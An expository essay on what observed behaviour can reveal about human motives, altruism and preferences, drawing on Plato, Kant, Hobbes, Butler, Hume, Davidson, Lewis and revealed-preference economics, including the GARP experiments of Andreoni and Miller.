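# Inferring Human Values and Altruism from Observed Behaviour

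## Acts, motives and values

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what someone cares about from what they do. People do this with one another every day. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists infer values in experiments on helping, and some AI researchers build systems that estimate a person's goals from a record of the person's actions.

Much of the argument has been about altruism. Clavien and Chapuisat (2013) recount in *Altruism across disciplines* that British moralists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including Thomas Hobbes and Joseph Butler, disputed whether people can act out of real concern for others or only out of self-interest. They thought the answer mattered for politics because a realistic political system had to suit human nature. The word "altruism" came into use around the middle of the nineteenth century, when the French philosopher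 Auguste Comte defined it as the motivation to act benevolently.

A single act can come from very different motives, a motive being the desire that leads a person to act. Suppose a woman puts ten pounds in a collecting box for a children's hospital. An onlooker can see the whole act and still not know why she gave. She may want sick children to get well, or she may want the satisfaction of giving (which economists call a warm glow), whatever the money does for the children. She may want to look generous to a colleague standing beside her, or the volunteer with the box may have caught her eye and giving was the quickest way to stop feeling guilty. She may give at every box she passes, out of habit. She may also have misread the label and believe she has just supported a cat shelter. That mistake concerns her beliefs, so it can occur with any of these motives.

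Researchers who study giving take most of these possibilities seriously. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, listed social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the wish for a warm glow as reasons to donate other than altruism. Bekkers and Wiepking (2011), in *A literature review of empirical studies of philanthropy*, reviewed more than 500 articles and identified eight mechanisms: awareness of need, solicitation, costs and benefits, altruism, reputation, psychological benefits, values and efficacy. Several of these are not motives. The volunteer's request explains why the woman gave on Tuesday and not on Monday, but not which of her desires it appealed to.

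### Where a chain of reasons stops

Philosophers sort desires by asking why a person has them. A desire is instrumental if the person has it only as a means to something else, and ultimate if the person wants the thing for its own sake. The woman puts her ten pounds in the box because she wants the hospital to have the money, and she wants that because she wants the children treated. This last desire may be ultimate, or she may want the children treated only because she will then feel pleased with herself. In both cases she has the same intermediate desires and gives the same amount.

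The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* defines psychological altruism as having an ultimate desire for another's well-being. Psychological egoism is the view that nobody has such a desire, because every chain of desires ends in self-interest. The arguments for and against egoism are old, and most do not rely on observation.

An act can also have more than one motive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, a driver slows down where children are playing because she cares about them and because she does not want a conviction for reckless driving. On the more usual understanding, her caution is both altruistic and self-interested, since real concern for the children is one of her motives. Clavien and Chapuisat count an action as psychologically altruistic only if no self-directed consideration helped to cause it. This stricter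 test excludes the driver's caution, and probably most ordinary kindness.

An observer cannot establish altruism just by ruling out selfishness, because some ultimate desires are neither for oneself nor for someone else's good. A person bent on revenge may want an enemy to suffer as an end in itself, and may ruin himself to bring it about. A man who returns a borrowed book on the promised day wants to keep his word, whereas buying his friend a book because he thought the friend would enjoy it would have been altruism. Others want to obey God, or to do what the people around them do when a collection box comes round.

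This last group is large. The psychologist Daniel Batson called the ultimate desire to uphold a moral principle "principlism", and held that there is no clear evidence whether anyone has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may have ultimate desires to comply with all sorts of cultural norms, most of which no philosopher would count as moral principles. A desire to comply with any of these norms could also explain the ten pounds, even if egoism is ruled out.

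An act done from habit may involve no ultimate desire at all. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, borrow a scheme from research on learning and decision-making. A goal-directed system selects actions by working out their consequences, a habitual system repeats whatever was rewarded in similar situations before, and a Pavlovian system produces inborn responses that helped the species' ancestors. If the woman reached for her purse out of habit, because giving had earned her smiles since childhood, then she was motivated by neither her own present interest nor the children's.

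### Four things called altruism

Much confusion comes from researchers in different fields using "altruism" to mean different things. Clavien and Chapuisat distinguish four senses, including reproductive altruism, which other writers call biological altruism.

| Sense | What makes something altruistic | What an observer would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | A desire for another's well-being for its own sake | Where the person's chain of reasons stops |
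| Preference | A preference for improving others' welfare at some cost to oneself, whatever lies behind it | A reliable pattern in the person's choices |
| Behavioural | A benefit to others at a cost to the agent, with no foreseeable compensation | Who gained and who lost |
| Biological (reproductive) | Higher fitness for others and permanently lower fitness for the actor | Effects on survival and offspring over a lifetime |

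Most worker honeybees never reproduce and spend their lives rearing the queen's offspring, which makes them a model example of biological altruism. The standard explanation is William Hamilton's theory of kin selection, in which genes for helping can spread when the help goes mainly to relatives who carry copies of them. The theory doesn't depend on the bees' motives, if any. The woman at the charity box, by contrast, may care deeply about the children, but giving ten pounds will hardly change how many descendants she has.

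People can also be behaviourally altruistic without being concerned for others. In laboratory games, many people will pay to punish a player who has treated others unfairly, even when they cannot gain anything by it. Economists call this "altruistic punishment" because it costs the punisher money and makes the cheat treat the next person better. Clavien and Chapuisat think that most punishers want revenge. Someone can also act out of concern for others without being behaviourally altruistic. Suppose a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket rings the box office purely so that somebody else can enjoy the seat. His act doesn't meet the behavioural definition because he gives up nothing he could have used.

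Preference altruism, the economist's version of altruism, deliberately ignores underlying motives. Someone who goes without luxuries and regularly gives the savings to charity has a preference for other people's welfare, in the sense that an economist can usefully include it in a description of her tastes. She would still be a preference altruist if she gave for the warm glow or to improve her chances of Paradise, but she would not be psychologically altruistic.

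Writers can slip quickly between these senses. Clavien and Chapuisat quote a 2003 article in which the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher define altruism purely by behaviour and then, on the same page, write about the "altruistic motives" of the people they studied, although their evidence was about costs and benefits. Time span is also a problem. An experimenter counts an act as costly if the player is poorer when the game ends, but the same generosity may be a good way to make friends over a lifetime.

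### What counts as behaviour alone

How much an observer can infer depends on what evidence the observer may use. On a strict reading, "behaviour alone" covers what people do and the circumstances in which they do it. For the charity box, that means the ten pounds, the street, the colleague standing by and the wording on the label. It also includes records covering many years and experiments that deliberately change the circumstances. It excludes brain scans and prior knowledge of human psychology, although this knowledge is much harder to leave out in practice. An onlooker who suspects that the woman was showing off is already relying on the knowledge that people like to impress their colleagues. The donation itself doesn't show this, and an observer who had never met a human being would not know it.

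Leaving out brain data loses less information than one might expect, because scans need interpreting too. Gęsiarz and Crockett warn against inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region that also serves other processes. For example, habitual actions and gifts made for the warm glow both engage the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, so activity there would not by itself distinguish between these two explanations for the ten pounds.

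Whether speech counts as observed behaviour is disputed. Talking is something people do, and if the woman says "I did it for the children", an observer would be foolish to ignore her. But her words are useful only to someone who knows what they mean and has some idea whether she is sincere. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker from scratch. As Gross describes it in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson's answer was that the interpreter would start with which sentences the speaker holds true, or prefers true, in which circumstances. This is limited evidence for a theory of meaning, but it still goes beyond behaviour, because holding a sentence true is a state of mind, and a parrot or a liar can produce the same sounds without it.

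Stokhof (2001), in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, observes that on Davidson's account verbal and non-verbal behaviour can be told apart but not separated, and that a habitual liar can be found out because what people say is linked to what they do. If the woman says she gives for the children's sake but walks past every collection box when she is alone, her behaviour is evidence against her claim. This check tests whether words and deeds agree, so someone who wants the children to be well and someone who wants to think of herself as a person who wants that could both pass it.

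### Predicting an act and explaining it

For many purposes, we don't need to know people's motives. A fundraiser can use last month's takings to estimate how much the donation box will hold by Friday. Clavien and Chapuisat accept that economists who describe or predict behaviour can mostly leave deeper motives aside, and that preference altruism suits this work better than psychological altruism.

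The pattern is no longer enough when circumstances change. Suppose two women have identical records of giving to the hospital's box, one because she wanted the children treated and the other because she wanted the glow. If the government then announces that it will cut the hospital's grant by a pound for every pound in the box, the first woman has no reason to give there and might look for another charity, while the second can carry on as before.

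Researchers on animal learning use the same idea to tell habits from goals. They train rats to press a lever for sweetened water, then pair the water with a chemical that causes nausea, so that the rats no longer want it. Rats with little training stop pressing, but rats with a great deal of training continue. An observer who had only seen both groups press the lever before the pairing could not have known that they would later behave differently.

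Grossman and Levy (2024), in *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, gave each of 960 online participants two dollars and set aside another two dollars for a charity of the participant's choice. Every dollar a participant donated reduced the experimenters' own contribution by a dollar, so the charity received the same amount regardless. Anyone who cared only about the charity would have done better to keep the money and donate it afterwards. Roughly half gave anyway. All participants had first answered questions to check that they understood the arrangement, which makes a simple mistake less likely. With no one apparently watching, the average gift was 25 cents. When a looping video of human eyes appeared on the screen, the average rose by about 8 cents, while the share of people who gave stayed much the same.

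Grossman and Levy take this as evidence of warm glow, most of it from looking good to oneself and a smaller part from looking good to others. Their design makes concern for the recipient a poor explanation of these gifts, but it is less good at ruling out habit. Gęsiarz and Crockett noted that earlier experiments of this type closely resemble the lever-pressing test, in that people persist in an action after its outcome has lost its value. They suggest that warm glow and habit may be the same process under two names. If so, there is one fewer rival explanation for the ten pounds than there appears to be, but no experiment of this type could show it, because both explanations lead to the same prediction.

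Motives also matter for praise and blame. A hospital can buy the same bandages whether a donor gave to help patients or to impress a colleague, and a strict consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may see no important difference between the two gifts. Most people and most moral philosophers do see a difference because they consider the intention behind an act, which is why behavioural altruism is a poor guide to moral worth. A good motive does not guarantee a good act, either. Someone who sincerely means to help can be wrong about what would help, and we can reasonably admire the motive while thinking that the person should have acted differently.

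The distinction matters most to someone who wants to help the woman get what she values. A person's values are what they care about across many situations, not only what they choose in one. Suppose a friend offers to donate for her while she is abroad. If she misread the label, a friend who copies her past choices will keep sending money to the wrong place, and telling her about the label would help her. If she gives for the glow, better information about where the money goes may not help her at all. Gęsiarz and Crockett cite research in which people were eager to donate but mostly unwilling to spend money to find out which actions support charities efficiently.

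Even a long record of kindness can mislead such a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical man who never does anything unless it is best for himself. He can still care about others, and he may be sincerely glad when what suits him also suits his neighbours. Each of his acts could be partly altruistic, and he could go for years without facing a conflict between his interests and theirs. A friend who concluded from those years that he would accept a loss for his neighbours' sake, and spent the man's money accordingly, would be acting against the man's rule.

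## Philosophical arguments about hidden motives

When doing the right thing also benefits the person who does it, an observer cannot easily tell why they did it. Plato built a thought experiment around this problem in the fourth century BC. In the second book of *The Republic*, Socrates argues with Plato's brothers, Glaucon and Adeimantus, about whether justice is worth having for its own sake. Socrates thinks it is, and that, like health, it also brings good results. Glaucon replies that most people put justice in the same category as exercise and medical treatment, which they find disagreeable and put up with only for the benefits.

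### Plato's ring and the just man

Glaucon supports the popular view with a story. Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia, climbs into a chasm after an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. The ring makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards, and he uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving such a ring to both a just man and an unjust man. He predicts that both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they liked, which would mean that the just man had only ever behaved well because he had to.

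This is only a prediction, and Glaucon says that he does not believe the popular view himself but wants to hear Socrates answer it. The test is still informative if a man starts stealing as soon as nobody can see him, because fear of getting caught then probably explains much of his earlier honesty. It is less informative if he stays honest, since he may love justice but may also be acting from habit or from a wish to think well of himself.

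The ring takes away the threat of punishment, but a man who seems just also receives honours and rewards, and as long as he does, Glaucon says, we cannot know whether he is just for their sake. So Glaucon takes away the just man's good name. Everyone must think him the worst of men until the day he dies, while a thoroughly unjust man enjoys a perfect reputation. Glaucon adds that people will whip the just man, rack him, burn out his eyes and impale him. (The Book of Job puts a devout man through a similar test.)

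Adeimantus points out that Glaucon has left one reward in place, which is repayment by the gods. Parents and poets recommend justice on the grounds that the gods will repay it, and a man can expect that repayment however badly his neighbours treat him. His motive depends on what he expects to receive, and it is much easier for an observer to ruin his reputation than to remove that expectation.

A man who fails the test by giving way on the rack may still have loved justice but feared pain more. The test also works only for an observer outside the city, because citizens who recognised the just man's motive would honour him for it, which would spoil the test.

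### Kant on what experience can establish

Immanuel Kant worried about rewards that nobody else can see. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785, often called the *Groundwork*), he claimed that experience can never establish with complete certainty that even one act was done purely from duty, meaning because it is right. He held that only acts done from duty have moral worth. Helping out of sympathy does not qualify, so the motive he was looking for is closer to Batson's "principlism" than to altruism.

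Kant's reason is that we see actions, whereas their moral worth depends on the principles behind them, which we don't see. Looking inward doesn't help either, because someone may examine his conscience as strictly as he can, find nothing except duty that could have moved him to a great sacrifice, and still be wrong. The real cause may have been "some secret impulse of self-love" that he mistook for duty, since people like to give themselves credit for noble motives. If Kant is right, the woman at the collecting box cannot settle the question by asking herself why she gave.

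Kant argued that we can't be certain an act was free of self-love, not that everyone is selfish. He granted that most of our actions conform to duty, although he thought that a closer look turns up "the dear self" everywhere. But hardly any claim about the world is completely certain, and the same doubt applies to the claim that self-love *was* behind a particular act. Kant could accept this doubt because he did not base morality on examples. He thought that sincerity in friendship would be a duty even if there had never been a sincere friend. Someone trying to find out what people actually value has to rely on examples, and therefore on probabilities.

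### Hobbes, Butler and Hume

Thomas Hobbes seems to have been confident that he knew people's motives. In a passage of *Leviathan* (1651) quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that nobody gives except with the intention of good to himself, because giving is voluntary and the object of every voluntary act is a man's "own good". The most natural reading of this is psychological egoism, though the encyclopedia's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* caution that scholars might dispute whether such passages give a philosopher's considered view.

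Hobbes's friend John Aubrey tells a story about him in *Brief Lives*, which MacTutor's *Hobbes Aubrey* reprints. A poor and infirm old man begged from Hobbes in the Strand, and Hobbes, looking at him with pity, gave him sixpence. A clergyman, Jasper Mayne, asked whether Hobbes would have done it if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said he would, because the old man's condition pained him, and the alms that relieved the old man also eased his own pain.

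Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop, answered this kind of explanation in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that we get pleasure from a thing only because we already want it. A hungry man enjoys eating bread but would not enjoy swallowing a stone, because his appetite is for food. Similarly, relieving the old man could ease Hobbes only if Hobbes already cared what happened to him. The egoist confuses the thing wanted with the satisfaction of getting it.

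Butler's argument shows that "she gave for the enjoyment" does not follow from "she enjoyed giving", but it does not refute egoism. The philosopher Elliott Sober has pointed out that the hungry man may want the bread only because he expects eating it to be pleasant. Distress at another person's suffering need not come from concern either. A train passenger can find a baby's crying unbearable and want only for the noise to stop. If Hobbes's pain was like that, he would have been just as content to turn the corner and forget the old man. Psychologists have since built experiments around the choice between helping and walking away.

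I think Butler has a better argument against another of Hobbes's suggestions, that charity is delight in one's own power to help. Butler replied that we often wish people well when we can do nothing for them, and are glad when somebody else helps them. Pleasure in one's own power cannot explain that gladness, and neither can warm glow, since the person who is glad has given nothing.

David Hume took up the argument in an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He described a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from that work. An egoist has to explain her behaviour by a selfish motive that she is unaware of. Hume thought that the simplest and most obvious explanation of a passion is usually the true one, and that philosophers preferred egoism because they were too fond of explaining everything by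 a single principle.

It is hard to judge whether egoism or Hume's view is simpler, since egoism needs fewer kinds of ultimate desire but Hume's view needs fewer steps to explain each act. The mother's grief is better evidence against egoism. She could nurse her child as a means to something else, but people do not grieve in order to gain anything. An egoist can reply that she grieves because she has lost a source of happiness, but then has to explain why this child's welfare made her happy.

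A person may have learned to care about others because caring brought her rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz that separates what a desire is for from how it arose. They still count a desire for another's well-being as altruistic, in a "non-classical" sense, when it grew out of rewards to the person who has it.

### Whether egoism is an empty claim

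Critics often complain that an egoist can explain any act as self-interested. In 1665, Hobbes told Aubrey that he wanted to do some good for his home town, Malmesbury, by endowing a free school there. An egoist might say that he wanted to be remembered. If he had planned to give anonymously, the egoist could say that he wanted to feel pleased with himself. If he had given up the idea, the egoist could say that he preferred an easier life. Because the egoist can explain every outcome, no outcome is evidence for egoism.

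One version of egoism holds that people always act on their own desires and therefore always act for themselves. This doesn't follow, because a person can desire someone else's good. If wanting a stranger to recover counts as selfish merely because the desire is one's own, then every voluntary act is selfish, and the word no longer distinguishes helping people from cheating them.

The claim that all *ultimate* desires are self-interested is not empty in this way, because it is false if even one person wants, for its own sake, that great works of art survive. Particular egoist explanations also make predictions. In the sixpence example, a man who gives only to end his own distress will take a cheaper way of ending it if he has one. The problem arises when an egoist answers each failed prediction by naming a new selfish desire. A defender of altruism could likewise say that every miser is saving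 for his grandchildren. Since both can invent whatever desires they need, the question is what should limit the desires we attribute to people.

### Beliefs and desires come together

Suppose a man at a party takes a friend's full glass of wine and pours it down the sink. He presumably wants to protect his friend if he believes the wine is poisoned, but he may want to spite him if he believes it is the best wine in the house. We attribute opposite desires to him for the same action, depending on what he believes.

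The same trade-off affects how *much* we think someone cares. Let *p* be the probability a donor assigns to her £10 getting a child vaccinated, and let *V* be the most she would pay to be sure of it. If she cares about nothing else and values that chance at *p* × *V*, she gives when *p* × *V* is greater than £10. An observer who assumes that *p* is 0.9 will conclude from her gift that *V* is more than about £11. If *p* is really 0.1, *V* is more than £100. The gift alone does not show whether she is confident and cares a little or doubtful and cares a great deal.

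Donald Davidson's radical interpreter has to understand a speaker without already knowing her language, so he cannot learn what she believes by asking her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he needs to know her beliefs to work out what her sentences mean, but needs to know what her sentences mean to work out her beliefs. Davidson's solution was to work out both together using a **principle of charity**, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is broadly consistent, and that her simplest beliefs are true and are about the things that cause them. If she makes a certain sound whenever a rabbit runs past, the interpreter guesses that the sound is about rabbits, tests the guess against what she says next, and keeps adjusting meanings and beliefs until they fit. Davidson later extended the argument to desires, and held that an interpreter must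 also find the speaker's values largely like his own.

### Lewis's constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the charges of his particles and how he would move in other circumstances, but nothing yet about his mind. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, not how anyone could find this out in practice. He proposed six principles that connect the physical facts to Karl's mind.

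| Principle | What a correct interpretation of Karl must do |
|---|---|
| Charity | Give him roughly the beliefs and desires that we would have in his place |
| Rationalization | Give him beliefs and desires that make his behaviour reasonable |
| Truthfulness | Treat him as trying to speak truly, and as expecting others to do so |
| Generativity | Derive the meanings of his sentences from a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
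| Manifestation | Let what he is disposed to say normally show what he believes |
| Triangle | Give him the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Rationalization by itself barely constrains how we interpret someone, because some pair of belief and desire will make almost any movement reasonable. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* presses this objection against Lewis and extends it to Charity, arguing that on one reading, whatever Karl, the person being interpreted, does will trivially confirm both principles. Egoism has long faced the same complaint. The complaint seems too strong for Charity, since Lewis's version excludes many interpretations. It requires that a single set of basic values would produce approximately our desires given our beliefs, and approximately Karl's given his. Lewis allows for differences in upbringing, such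 as whether Karl has learned to like raw eel.

That requirement strongly affects whether an interpreter judges Karl to be altruistic. An interpreter who thinks people care about one another for their own sake will expect Karl to do so, while a convinced egoist will expect him not to. Lewis saw that charity relies on the interpreter's own opinion about what is worth wanting, and asked whether we would rather use an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply, but it means the answer about Karl's motives comes partly from the interpreter.

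### What kind of principle charity is

Charity doesn't seem to be something we learn from experience. Most people do turn out to be fairly sensible, but we can find this out only by interpreting them, and we use charity when we do. Charity also seems unlike a convention such as driving on the left, because we could replace a convention with a different rule, and it is hard to see what rule could replace charity. An interpreter who assumed that people's beliefs were mostly false and unconnected would have no reason to interpret any sound or movement one way rather than another.

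Davidson therefore regarded charity as a condition of interpreting anyone at all. As Avramides summarises his lesson, the principle "is not optional". An interpreter can withdraw a particular attribution if it is wrong, but not the general presumption that the person makes sense. Lewis thought that common-sense principles partly define what beliefs and desires are, but that it is also a well-confirmed fact that human beings have states that fit the definition.

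Davidson's argument is convincing for a modest form of charity: we could not recognise a mind in something whose behaviour showed no pattern of reasons. Davidson also denies that such a mind could exist unrecognised, which is harder to accept. But the argument doesn't show whether the donor was moved by concern for the children or a wish for the glow, since both are familiar human desires and both make the donation reasonable. To choose between them, an interpreter needs further evidence or a further assumption about what people are like, and should not present that assumption as a condition of recognising a mind.

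### Whether there is a further fact to find

Kant assumed that an act has a real motive, even if nobody can ever be certain what it is. Some theorists of interpretation doubt this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Davidson's view that several interpretations will always fit a person's behaviour equally well, and that this is not just a gap in our knowledge, because beliefs and meanings are patterns in behaviour as a whole.

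Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. There may be no interpretation that fits all his principles perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and different compromises may be equally good. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly, and said that a proof that they could would show only that we had missed a constraint. He called this position a credo and gave no proof of it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that the best scheme for interpreting Karl's whole kind is correct by definition. If several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those schemes conflict.

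Daniel Dennett went further in essays of the 1980s and early 1990s, arguing that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by taking the "intentional stance" really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. Taking this stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He accepted that two sets of beliefs and desires attributed to the same agent could differ substantially, with no deeper fact to make one of them right.

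Some questions about motives are still worth asking on Dennett's view. He can recognise a difference between a donor who would stop giving if the government cancelled out her gift and one who would carry on, even if the government never does this. But he has no reason to say that Kant's secret impulse of self-love exists if it would never change what a person does in any circumstances.

Someone who thinks of desires as causes can disagree. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of practical reasoning, a desire and a belief together cause another desire. Whether the woman wants the children treated because she wants to feel pleased with herself then depends on what happens inside her, and her behaviour might never show the answer. Lewis's interpreter, who knows all the physical facts about Karl, could look for it. But Dennett doubted that beliefs and desires match neatly with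 separate brain states. If hers don't, there may be no point inside her at which the chain of reasons stops.

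## What single choices can prove about preferences

Economists can study what people want without finding their ultimate reasons for wanting it. They record what someone chose and what else she could have had, and check whether her choices are consistent. If they are, economists attribute a preference to her based on those choices and call it a revealed preference.

### From Samuelson to Afriat

In the 1930s, economists explained purchases by assuming that shoppers rank the things they can buy, but doubted that anyone could measure the satisfaction, or utility, behind the ranking. In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove "the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics and work only from observable choices, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*.

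Samuelson's rule is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. If someone picks A when she could have had B, she never picks B when she could have had A. Because the rule compares only two things at a time, it misses some inconsistencies. A shopper who picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea has not reversed any single choice, yet no ranking fits all three. Hendrik Houthakker fixed this in 1950 with a strong axiom that covers chains of choices of any length.

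The version generally used today is the generalised axiom, or GARP, which also allows for ties. Suppose a chain of choices leads from A to B, because she picked A over B, or picked A over C and C over B, and so on. GARP forbids her to pick B when A would have cost *less* than she had to spend. It allows the choice if A would have cost exactly what she had, because she may be indifferent between the two.

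### Forty tokens on two days

These rules apply to giving if we treat another person's gain as something people can buy. Suppose Anna has 40 tokens on Monday. Each is worth 3 points to her if she keeps it or 1 point to a stranger if she gives it away. On Tuesday she has another 40, each worth 1 point to her or 3 to the stranger. Beth faces the same two decisions.

| | Monday: 3 points if kept, 1 if given | Tuesday: 1 point if kept, 3 if given |
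|---|---|---|
| Anna | Keeps 30 tokens: 90 points for her, 10 for the stranger | Keeps 36 tokens: 36 points for her, 12 for the stranger |
| Beth | Keeps 4 tokens: 12 points for her, 36 for the stranger | Keeps 36 tokens: 36 points for her, 12 for the stranger |

On Monday, Anna could have had Tuesday's result for 24 of her 40 tokens, using 12 to get herself 36 points and 12 to get the stranger 12 points. She chose something else, so she reveals a preference for Monday's result. She could not have had Monday's result on Tuesday, when 90 points for herself would have taken 90 tokens, so her choices are consistent.

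Beth could also have had Tuesday's result on Monday for 24 tokens. But on Tuesday she could have had Monday's result for 24 tokens too, 12 for her own points and 12 for the stranger's 36. Each day she turned down the other day's result, even though it would have left her with 16 tokens to spare, so her choices violate both WARP and GARP. Either choice would be reasonable by itself, but no ranking that treats more points as better could produce both.

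In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this kind of consistency is all that the theory requires. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state his theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*: a set of choices could have come from someone maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. In symbols, let *x*ᵢ be what a person chose on occasion *i*, and let *p*ᵢ · *x* be what any alternative *x* would have cost her then. Her choices satisfy GARP if and only if there is such a function *U* with

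*U*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *U*(*x*) whenever *p*ᵢ · *x* ≤ *p*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ, on every occasion *i*.

Afriat also showed how to build the function. As Forges and Minelli explain in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, he reduced the problem to a set of linear inequalities. We look for a utility *u*ᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each occasion, where λᵢ stands for the value of one more token, such that for every pair of occasions

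*u*ⱼ ≤ *u*ᵢ + λᵢ(*p*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ).

With both λs set to 1, Anna's utility on Monday must exceed her utility on Tuesday by at least 16 and at most 53⅓. Utilities of 20 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday satisfy this. No utilities work for Beth, because each day's utility would have to be lower than the other's.

Utilities of 50 and 0 also fit Anna's two choices, but they lead to different predictions. Afriat's function gives any result *x* the smallest of the values *u*ᵢ + λᵢ(*p*ᵢ · *x* − *p*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ). With utilities of 20 and 0, it implies that Anna would rather have 60 points for herself and 30 for the stranger than 120 for herself and none for the stranger, while 50 and 0 imply the opposite. Two choices are therefore far from enough to identify how much the stranger's points matter to her.

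### Andreoni and Miller's givers

Andreoni and Miller (2002) ran this test on 176 economics students and reported the results in *Giving According to GARP*. Each student made eight decisions, or eleven in the last of the five sessions, about how to divide tokens with an anonymous fellow student. There were 40 to 100 tokens to divide, each worth one to four points to either person, and each point was worth ten cents. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid both students for it. They prepared the payments in another room and put them in envelopes so that classmates could not see who had been generous.

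Two of the decisions were the ones Anna and Beth faced. The students gave away an average of 8 of their 40 tokens when a token was worth three points to them and one to the other student, and 12.8 when it was worth one point to them and three to the other student. When a token was worth the same to both, they gave away about 23 per cent of their tokens.

Eighteen of the 176 students violated at least one axiom. For fourteen of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction. Andreoni and Miller measured the severity of the violations by how far they would have to shrink a student's budgets before the contradictions disappeared. A score of 1 on this index means hardly at all. Only three students scored below the suggested threshold of 0.95, and the least consistent scored 0.83.

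This would mean little if almost anyone could pass. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random, and found that 78 per cent violated the axioms over eight decisions and 95 per cent over eleven. They also cite a study by Aurelio Mattei in which 30 to 50 per cent of people chose inconsistently among eight consumer goods. His subjects made 20 decisions and had more chances to contradict themselves, so it is hard to say that people give more consistently than they shop. But the students' giving was clearly orderly. Eckel (2021), reviewing the experiment in *Giving according to GARP*, concludes that people respond to the price of giving much as they respond to prices in a shop.

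The students' choices were orderly but followed different patterns. Three simple rules exactly described the choices of 76 students, and Andreoni and Miller sorted the other 100 by which rule came closest. In the table, *s* is the student's own payoff and *o* is the other student's.

| Type of giver | Rule | Utility function | Exact fit | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Keep everything | *s* | 40 | 43 |
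| Equal shares | Give both people the same payoff | the smaller of *s* and *o* | 25 | 28.5 |
| Largest total | Give each token to whoever it is worth more to | *s* + *o* | 11 | 28.5 |

(One student was equally close to two of the rules, hence the halves.)

Andreoni and Miller then used these types to predict how often people had cooperated in their earlier experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They predicted that between 6 and 22 per cent of choices would be cooperative, and the actual figure was 20 per cent.

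In the last session, the experimenters fixed the division of tokens and let 34 students decide how much every token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. A student who held 10 tokens while the other held 130 could lower the value, losing a little money to make the other student lose a lot. Eight of the 34 lowered the value at least once, mostly when they were behind. These eight also cared about the other student's payoff, but they sometimes wanted it to be smaller.

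### Why the other person's payoff counts

These results show that many people are preference altruists, and that a utility function can describe how much they will give up. The function includes the other student's payoff because the choices vary with it. It would have the same form if the student wanted the other person to do well, thought fairness required equal shares, or enjoyed a warm glow for each point she handed over. A student who splits the points evenly at every price could have any of these motives, and asking her to divide more tokens at more prices would not show which. An experimenter would have to vary something else, as Grossman and Levy did with their video of human eyes.

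Amartya Sen had already argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that a single preference ranking conflates things we should keep apart, and he distinguished sympathy from commitment. A woman acts from sympathy if she helps others because their suffering makes her feel worse. She acts from commitment if their suffering does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks it wrong and is ready to do something about it. Economists can easily accommodate sympathy by including other people's welfare in her utility function, which is why Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, regards it as the lesser threat to the standard theory. Commitment is harder to accommodate because she may knowingly choose something that leaves her worse off, and her choices then no longer show what is good for her, even by her own standards.

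Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy is angry, although he admits that he would have taken the small one, which is the one he got. If he would have taken it out of sympathy, because he was pleased to see his friend eat well, he would have nothing to complain about. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of good manners, and that he expected the same manners from his friend. An economist who had recorded only which apple he would take could not tell the two motives apart.

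### The last apple in the bowl

In later work, Sen described a case in which good manners lead someone to violate the axioms themselves. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the bowl and takes nothing, because she does not want to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. This violates WARP, because she would choose an apple over nothing only when a second apple is available. Her choices are still consistent to anyone who knows the custom, since she likes apples but doesn't want to be rude.

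An economist can fairly reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, so the guest never reverses a choice between the same two things. But the same argument would also make Beth's choices consistent, because tokens on a Monday and tokens on a Tuesday could count as different goods. If every such difference counted, nobody could ever violate the axioms. To use GARP, an economist has to decide which differences between situations matter to the person choosing, and that person's choices do not settle this.

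### Beliefs and mistakes

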